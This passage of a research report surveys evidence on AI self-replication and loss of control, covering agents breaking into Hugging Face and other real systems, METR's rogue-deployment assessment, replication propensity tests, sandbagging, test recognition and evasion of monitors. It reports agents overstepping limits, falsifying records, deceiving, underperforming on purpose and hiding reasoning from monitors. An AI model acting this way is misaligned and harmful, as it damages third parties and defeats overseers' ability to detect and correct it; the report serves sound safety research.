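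OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR had AI analysts examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 were seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had and received full marks.

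The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. A few held back from particular steps, and one declined to take part. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack took part in it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

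OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. It says that in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to use, and were sometimes rewarded for it. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI is the only source for it, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation also did not cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or anything that happened after July 13.

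METR's investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes in the analysis and could not rule out that it was sometimes misleading. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that any removal important to its conclusions is noted. The broad account seems reliable, because OpenAI and METR agree on it and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. The counts of motives are much less reliable, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

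### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and affected three organisations.

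The circumstances were quite different from those of OpenAI's test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. The models did not have to break out of anything, and they used basic hacking techniques once they were outside. As in OpenAI's test, Anthropic's misuse filters were off, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

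Each incident involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on.
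- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

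Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. That is fair for much of what happened, since a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is following its instructions, and a person in the same position might do the same. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised that a system was real, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 also went further than it should have. The company is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that one run is very little evidence.

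The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar case in the same month, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

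### Which parts of the scenario happened

In all of these incidents, the model kept running where its testers had put it, while its commands took effect outside the test environment. The same distinction applies to Claude Mythos Preview's sandbox escape in April 2026. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running an agent's commands, and escaping one does not give the agent a copy of its weights. The escape was still a warning that containment can fail, and it involved a model whose release Anthropic restricted.

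| Part of the scenario | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | Shown, including flaws nobody knew about | Shown, with basic techniques | Attempted; the most serious attempts failed |
| Unauthorised access to real systems | Shown | Shown at three organisations | No break-in described |
| Obtaining their own weights | None described | None, according to Anthropic | None described |
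| Starting a copy elsewhere | None described | None, according to Anthropic | None described |
| Lasting presence | About two days at Hugging Face; on and off for weeks in OpenAI's systems | Unclear | Up to three days of activity, until AISI stopped the runs |
| Avoiding detection | Some effort against automated checks, little against people | At least two victims noticed nothing | One agent disguised its earlier activity |
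| Acting without an instruction | Chose the target, to pass a test | Chose real targets, often taking them for part of the test | Chose real targets; what they believed is unclear |

The incidents are most informative about the top two rows. Unlike the undefended networks in the earlier experiments, Hugging Face is a working technology company with a security team, and OpenAI's agents still got deep into its systems in less than a day. This shows that hundreds of agents working together with a generous computing budget can break into a reasonably well-run company, but not that one agent could.

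OpenAI's technical report describes no agent taking model weights, which an agent would need to copy itself, though the report doesn't expressly rule this out. The agents controlled dozens of machines at Hugging Face and used a hacked environment at a cloud company as a base, but OpenAI describes them using these for access and storage while the models still ran on OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI could therefore switch the models off, which would be impossible in the replication scenario. It began stopping the test runs on July 19, within hours of the alert, and reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by July 23.

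Even then, OpenAI had overlooked another version of the research model that was still in light use, which it found and shut down on July 29. Kinniment and colleagues assumed that a developer knows roughly how many copies of its model are running. That is probably still true, but a company can lose track of a version even when it is looking hard and the model isn't hiding.

It is harder to judge how long the agents could have kept their access to Hugging Face's systems. The attack was already fading before the company shut them out, because many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended together early on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process stopped them but doesn't know what it was. If those runs had continued, the agents might have become harder to remove, or Hugging Face might have removed them just as quickly.

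The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems was more durable. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal service on July 6, agents took only about two days to reach the internet again and set up a new message board. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Most published breakdowns of the scenario treat persistence as a copy staying on a machine, but here the access and knowledge persisted without any single agent having to survive. Removing every running agent could therefore still leave later agents an easy way to regain access.

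OpenAI's agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Their activity was conspicuous enough to cause an outage, yet it went unrecognised for weeks. Two of the three organisations that Claude attacked noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, perhaps months later in one or both cases, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. These delays were probably due more to a lack of monitoring than to any skill at concealment. Even so, a real copy of a model could go unnoticed on a neglected server just as well as on one chosen for concealment.

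### The question of motive

The largest gap in the experiments is that they told the models to break in and copy themselves. The incidents partly fill it, because nobody asked the agents to attack a real company. But the testers had given every agent a hacking task and removed some of its safeguards, so the incidents are very different from the imagined scenario in which a model starts to replicate during ordinary work. They fit the case Anthony Aguirre described, in which a person sets the goal and the system breaks rules to reach it.

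METR found behavior close to the pursuit of resources. Of the 100 agents whose motives it classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials, and many pursued abilities that might be useful to the group without a clear idea of how these would help with a particular task. Theorists had predicted roughly this behavior, reasoning that more access is useful for almost any goal.

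The related prediction, that agents trained on long tasks will try to keep themselves running, was less accurate. Agents close to the end of their computing budget often handed their notes to another agent. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to such an experiment after other agents pressed it. Any attachment these agents had was to the task and the group. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of an individual model trying to preserve itself, but less so about the risk from a population of copies, because a population can persist very well when its members are expendable.

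### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, each giving METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

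METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this limit means the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. An agent would need those abilities to survive an investigation, so this weakness largely explains why METR judged small deployments plausible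 but not robust ones.

On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be evaded.

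The Hugging Face incident, four months later, was an unplanned test of this assessment, which held up rather well. The agents overstepped their limits because their tasks were too hard. They were poor at hiding and lost their access once OpenAI made a serious effort to remove them. They were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them itself. But someone reading the report in May would probably not have guessed that about 1,200 agents could organise themselves on a company's systems for more than a week before its staff understood what was happening. The finding about robustness assumed that the company was already investigating. When a company isn't investigating, or investigates the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in early July, much clumsier agents can keep operating for a while.

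METR openly acknowledges the weaknesses of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise this information, and METR noted when they had done so only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Because METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies, it contested only some removals and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not need. A reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and the central one was unflattering to the companies. But under this arrangement, the report is better evidence of the risks METR found than of the absence of other risks.

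The assessment also goes out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and the models it examined are now several releases old. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What incidents add to experiments

An experiment contains only the obstacles its designers put there. The incidents included others, and several of them stopped or hindered the AI. Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number so it could publish its malicious software. It failed at every method it tried of getting money for the number, but found a way around the problem. The public site's security system later removed the software. In AISI's case, a suspicious maintainer stopped an agent that was prepared to invent people. These episodes suggest that the simplifications in RepliBench matter, though a handful of anecdotes cannot show how much.

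They also revealed behaviour that nobody had thought to test. Replication tests mostly examine one agent at a time. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and shared discoveries, and METR believes that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time. Testing each agent separately would have underestimated what the group could do.

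No test of a model would have shown that OpenAI's on-call staff would let a suspicious run continue, or that Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood who had closed off internet access. These failures by the companies determine how long an agent can act before somebody intervenes, and only real events or very realistic exercises reveal them.

### Why the number of incidents says little about frequency

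Counting the incidents doesn't show whether this sort of behaviour is common or rare, because the published figures would support either conclusion. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as often. Among the agents already on OpenAI's message board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than nine in ten took part.

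These rates differ so much because they measure different things. Anthropic's total covers very many tests in which a model could have reached the internet but may have had no reason to. AISI's covers two hacking exercises with internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's figure counts only agents that had already joined a group of rule-breakers. AISI says it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

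The runs are not independent of each other. In AISI's tests, some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others within hours. The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one event or 700, depending on the definition, and the usual margin-of-error formulas don't apply to either number.

The setting in which a model runs also has a large effect on its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of a commercial product. If that result holds up, a rate measured in stripped-down tests could be a hundred times too high for ordinary customers but about right for other stripped-down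 tests.

Finally, the public learns only of incidents that somebody notices and decides to disclose. The expected number of reported incidents is roughly

R = N × p × d × r,

where N is the number of runs, p is the chance of an incident in each run, d is the chance that somebody detects it, and r is the chance that the company then reports it. Suppose that one company carries out a million runs with p at one in 100,000, and another carries out 100,000 runs with p at one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) If each detects half of its incidents and reports all of those, each will report five, although the second company's agents misbehave ten times as often.

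Only p describes the agents, and outsiders seldom know the other three. For example, METR's report doesn't give the exact number of ExploitGym runs because OpenAI removed some of those details as commercially sensitive. Detection can also change quickly. Anthropic had missed its earliest incident since April, but it identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look. A company may therefore report no incidents because its agents are careful or because it hasn't looked for any.

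None of these agents is known to have copied its weights, which is mildly reassuring given how much access some of them had. But the same reasoning applies here. They had little reason to make a copy, since one running elsewhere would not have helped any of them capture a flag.

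## Tests of whether models try, and whether they hide what they can do

A model that can copy itself may never try to. This hardly matters if a criminal gives the order, but for a rogue agent the chance of a working copy is a product:

P(copy) = P(the model tries) × P(the copy works, given that the model tries).

The closed-network experiments measured only the second factor. Ability alone is a poor predictor of what a model will do. In simulations run by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to complete harmful tasks unnoticed. The researchers attributed this to differences in how well the two models evaded monitoring.

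In a propensity test, evaluators give the model an ordinary goal and an opportunity to replicate, without telling it to replicate, and see whether it does. The refusals that Air and colleagues counted are no substitute, since they show only whether a model will obey a request to replicate.

### Replication in the course of an ordinary job

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, had AI agents manage an online service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. Each agent was part of the service, so adding capacity meant starting another copy of the agent. In one task, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring response times back to normal. In the other, an automated process kept shrinking the service and the agent had to keep it available. Neither task's instructions mentioned replication.

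The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, giving 21 versions. Each version attempted each job ten times. The researchers reported that over half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, meaning that they made more copies than the job needed. In the full results, 14 versions made too many copies at least once when the service was overloaded, and 11 did so when it was shrinking. Air and colleagues later summarised the finding as over half of the models attempting to replicate, but in each job 18 of the 21 versions made at least one copy.

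| Model | Overloaded: made a copy | Overloaded: made too many | Shrinking: made a copy | Shrinking: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

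Qwen2.5-72B looks like the most reckless model in the table on one job and one of the most restrained on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite pattern. These differences are too large to be noise, even with only ten runs, because zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of at most about 28 percent, and nine in ten with a rate of at least about 60 percent. A model's propensity in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to its propensity in another, even when the jobs are similar.

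Zhang and colleagues also combined their measurements into a risk score:

risk = S × (½ × O + ½ × A),

where S is the share of runs in which the agent made a copy, O is the share in which it made too many, and A is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A model has to replicate and overdo it to score highly. The total can dominate, though. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of its ten runs on the overloaded service but still scored 0.55, apparently because that run produced a great many.

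### Did the setting invite the behaviour?

The obvious objection is that the agents were doing their job. An engineer whose website is slowing down adds servers, and Zhang and colleagues accept that replication was a legitimate solution for the overloaded service. The same objection applies to the shrinking service, because the researchers counted that job as complete only if the agent set up a new, separate deployment of itself.

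They reply that simple triggers are needed to isolate what causes the behaviour, much as crash tests simplify real accidents. They also point out that many individual developers give agents direct control of a cluster without the access controls a large company would have. These are good reasons to run the test, but competent maintenance is still not evidence of a wish to spread.

Counting excess copies partly answers the objection, since the job didn't require them. But an agent can make too many copies by mistake. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the same laboratory, describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already set up a stable replacement for the shrinking service. According to that account, the agent saw the original still shrinking, misread this as a sign that the work wasn't finished, and started another deployment.

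The effect of extended reasoning also suggests that some of the excess copying was a mistake. On the overloaded service, the smaller Qwen3 model made too many copies in five runs with extended reasoning and seven without it, and the larger one did so in eight runs with it and ten without. These differences are small, but in its written reasoning the smaller model checked whether its last change had worked before adding more copies. Huang and colleagues, however, found that reasoning increased misaligned motives in Qwen models. Both findings could be right if reasoning prevents careless errors but also makes a model more likely to pursue an unintended goal.

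A follow-up test comes closer to measuring propensity. Zhang and colleagues repeated the overloaded-service job with four of the 21 versions but forbade them to use any of the cluster's resources, so making a copy now meant disobeying an instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini replicated in two runs out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still replicated in nine. The paper's text says that the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in all ten runs.

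The researchers then told the agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. The number of o4-mini runs that produced a copy rose from two to three. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one run can't support that conclusion.

The closed models copied only the agent program and its settings. The copies kept using the developer's model over the internet, although the paper's definition of self-replication includes the weights. The 2025 and 2026 editions of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* both report work from this line of experiments, so they don't count as independent confirmation. None of the models is newer than mid-2025.

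### Overstepping limits in newer tests

Most propensity results published in 2026 concern whether a model will break rules or attack systems outside its task when the task is hard, which is close to replication. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation to test for the same behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag planted in surrounding infrastructure that the agent was not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training but says it did not build training exercises to match this test. It warns that two planted services provide limited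 evidence about other situations.

AISI's test of the same model was less reassuring. It simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into a software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent). The model often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

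OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another AI model to simulate the software tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about 630 flags per million tasks, so any one user would rarely see such behaviour, but a company running many agents would see more of it. Published examples include using a service's secret credentials without permission and weakening a safeguard on software releases. Neither model received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

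Anthropic's results are mixed too. Claude Sonnet 5 showed less self-initiated risky behaviour than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive.

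These findings are relevant to replication because a model that breaks rules to finish a task might copy itself if that would help. But they don't show how often that would happen, and there is little direct evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and graded how well each one measured what it set out to measure, how completely, and how far its findings would apply in the real world. It rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting findings. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a model would replicate itself, and covers models only up to mid-2025.

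### Hiding ability from evaluators

A copy running on a stolen server would have to hide its activity from the people who defend the network. A model being tested could hide its ability from evaluators by sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. These take different skills, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other. If a model might be sandbagging, a low score on a capability test does not show that it lacks the skill.

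Models can sandbag when told to. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed in its 2025 trends report that they can do so subtly, and that even open-weight models several generations behind the best can do this. More recently, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much better than its predecessor at underperforming without alerting the monitors.

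To check whether models sandbag without being told to, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no case in which a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo also found that the goals researchers put in a model's standing instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. A model can therefore sandbag because it has an incentive to, without being told to. AISI's search shows only that sandbagging was not apparent in ordinary test runs.

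### What the search could have missed

AISI's search relied mainly on what the models wrote. Suppose that a fraction p of runs involve sandbagging and that the monitor catches a fraction d of those. If the runs are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an approximate upper limit on p:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d).

With 2,700 transcripts and a perfect monitor, the upper limit on the rate of sandbagging is about 0.1 percent. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1 percent. If models never write down that they are sandbagging, a monitor that depends on such statements catches nothing, and the search sets no limit. Nobody knows d, the share of cases a monitor catches, for unprompted sandbagging, because there are no confirmed cases to test a monitor on.

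Monitors that read a model's output also struggle to tell deliberate failure from genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. AISI had better results with deception probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. The probes worked on small models at every difficulty level, but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Sandbagging was harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform.

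Written reasoning has since become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI measured how often models could follow arbitrary instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra can also do much harder tasks without written reasoning. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't instruct it to hide anything, it wrote less. OpenAI found no evidence that it can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which may limit what it could hide. If AISI's search were repeated on GPT-6 Astra and again found nothing, the result would be less reassuring than the original.

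Searches can also miss cases simply because they don't cover every transcript. After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its automated search had overlooked.

### Recognising a test

A test can be misleading even if the model isn't sandbagging. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing it does is real, as Claude Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's incidents.

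Evidence that models recognise tests has become much stronger since the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. They rated situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because the tests could not separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. They also found that a more generous way of scoring could have reversed the rating. Newer evaluations count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test:

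| Setting | Model | Share of runs in which the model mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
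| Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. All these figures are probably underestimates of how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without writing it down.

This makes good results hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. AISI raised a similar doubt about the attacks in its simulated exercise. If GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the 12 percent rate would be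 much weaker evidence about attacks on real systems.

OpenAI checked for this effect by leaving out the replayed tasks in which either model mentioned a test. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53 percent fewer on all tasks. This is mildly reassuring, although the check can't remove cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning. Other researchers are trying to make the tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes tests of whether a model will try to take its own weights. More realistic tests may help for a while, but evaluators will need to keep improving them as models get better at recognizing them.

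### Hiding from defenders

The public evidence is weakest on whether a copy could avoid detection on someone else's network, because neither the closed-network experiments nor AISI's published ranges included active defenders. Irregular's evasion challenges provide little evidence about whether a copy could last for weeks on a monitored network.

There is more evidence about hiding from an AI company's own monitors. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems and keep it hidden. Some of the tasks involved starting a model outside the company's monitoring, which is close to a rogue deployment. The model often got past monitors that had access only to its reasoning, but almost never got past a sensitive one that had access to a record of everything it did, which a hacked company would not have. OpenAI's production monitoring did less well and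 sometimes did not treat the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

Huang and colleagues tested evasion with a monitor that read each record after the agent had finished. They did this because monitoring agents in real time is still rudimentary and hard to scale. This test can show whether someone would eventually spot the misbehaviour, but not whether they would do so in time to stop it.

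Some of this gap is deliberate. Guan and colleagues left stealth features out of their worm to avoid aiding crime, and publishing a successful test of a stealthy worm could also help criminals. Governments and companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't assess unpublished results. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to produce fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

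The missing evidence could decide whether a population of copies grows or dies out. If each copy starts b new copies a day and lasts an average of L days before someone removes it, it leaves

R = b × L

successors on average. Suppose that a copy starts a new one every three days. (These numbers are invented.) If defenders take five days to remove each copy, R is about 1.7 and the population grows. If they take two days, R is about 0.7 and it dies out. The experiments give some idea of b under easy conditions, but none of them measured L against real defenders. Nor can b simply be carried over to a stealthier agent, which might have to work more slowly to avoid attention.

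Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network so that other researchers can try out defences on it. Without building a stealthier worm, vetted researchers could release the existing one there and time how long ordinary security teams take to find and remove it. If the teams often missed a worm that makes no effort to hide, stealth would hardly matter. If they caught it within minutes, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how well they would do against a quieter worm.

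No one has published figures on how long copies would survive, so any overall estimate of the scenario's likelihood includes a guess about this. Two people could accept every result on hacking and copying and still reach opposite conclusions because they guess differently. The best public evidence for the more reassuring view is METR's early 2026 finding that agents were poor at stealth. An estimate should state how long it assumes a copy would last, and against what kind of defender.

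## What test results can and cannot establish

AI companies have mostly used capability tests to make inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks a skill it would need to cause harm. If replication requires a skill that a model clearly lacks, the model can't replicate, even if it is inclined to and its developer guards it poorly. Goemans and colleagues considered this the simplest and best understood argument for a model's safety, and observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, sometimes without stating it.

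### The argument and its premises

In nuclear energy, aviation and railways, engineers write such arguments down in a safety case. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An inability argument has a simple structure:

- a model that could carry out the scenario would have the skill;
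- a model that had the skill would pass the test;
- this model fails the test, so it lacks the skill and cannot carry out the scenario.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion can be wrong only if one of these statements is false. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer would have to show. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies that could lead to disaster and designs tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could do. The model must fail the tasks even after training on them, and must go on failing for as long as it is in use. For self-replication, this comes down to five premises:

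- the division of the scenario into parts is complete;
- the test is easier than the real task;
- elicitation was strong, so the score is close to the model's best;
- the model did not sandbag;
- later tools will not close the gap.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that the safety case describe the ways it could fail, which they call defeaters. Each of the five premises has serious defeaters.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks one skill fails if evaluators have overlooked a route that doesn't need that skill. *Safety Cases* therefore requires a red team that is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI systems. It was easier to believe a red team could be that good before agents began finding flaws nobody knew about. Watching for new kinds of attack after release, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, is sensible for most cybercrime but a weak defence against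 self-replication, because a developer can't withdraw copies that have already spread. A developer can't recall an open-weight model either, and Goemans and colleagues say a safety case for such a model needs more foresight.

Most tests are easier than reality in some respects and harder in others. A test is easier if its target has one simple flaw and no defenders. It is harder if the agent has to break into one particular target, because an agent on the internet could skip a difficult machine and look for a weaker one. Evaluators also limit how much text a model may process, while an attacker with enough money need not. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may have no proper solution, and failing a task like that reveals nothing about a model's skill.

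A weak harness can make a capable model fail. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the evaluators elicited the capability. It cites work by METR in which elicitation quality mattered much more than model version on certain agent tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute found that after two weeks of concentrated work on the harness, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on a set of cyber tasks. The improved harness also reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the text that an unoptimised one needed. A gain of ten points could easily change the verdict on a model just below a limit, though it wouldn't for one that scores near zero on everything.

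The requirement that a model fail even after training on the task is even harder to meet. Outside evaluators such as the institute often lack the access needed to train the model, so much of their testing omits a step that the standard form of the argument depends on. No evaluator can prove that a better harness doesn't exist. A team can show only that it tried hard and that its last few improvements made little difference.

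Evaluators have found little sign that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being prompted to in ordinary test runs, but their methods would miss some sandbagging. Further training helps reveal abilities that a model is hiding. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password.

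Researchers can also add random noise to a model. Its scores fall predictably if it has been doing its best, but sometimes rise if it has been underperforming on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that both methods can expose what no test of the unchanged model's behaviour could, because the altered model may no longer respond to the cue that made it hide the ability. This is a strong reason to let evaluators alter models. However, these methods don't always work, and a model that researchers trained to hide an ability may be easier to unlock than one that learned to hide it in some other way.

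A test result can't establish what a model could do with tools built after the test. A model's weights don't change after release, but people keep improving the software around it, known as a harness. This is one reason Kinniment and colleagues gave for not treating their 2023 results as an upper limit on a model's risk. In the UK AI Security Institute's data on software engineering, the best outside harness in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over the best model with a minimal harness. Historically, even the newest models with a basic harness did not match the best agents built on the previous generation of models. The institute saw the gap narrowing by 2025 but couldn't tell whether that would last.

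The developer of a closed model can repeat the tests when better tools appear and restrict the model if it starts passing. But an argument that an open-weight model lacks these capabilities has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

These doubts accumulate. Suppose that each of the five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the others are. (The number is invented.) The chance that all five are true is

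0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

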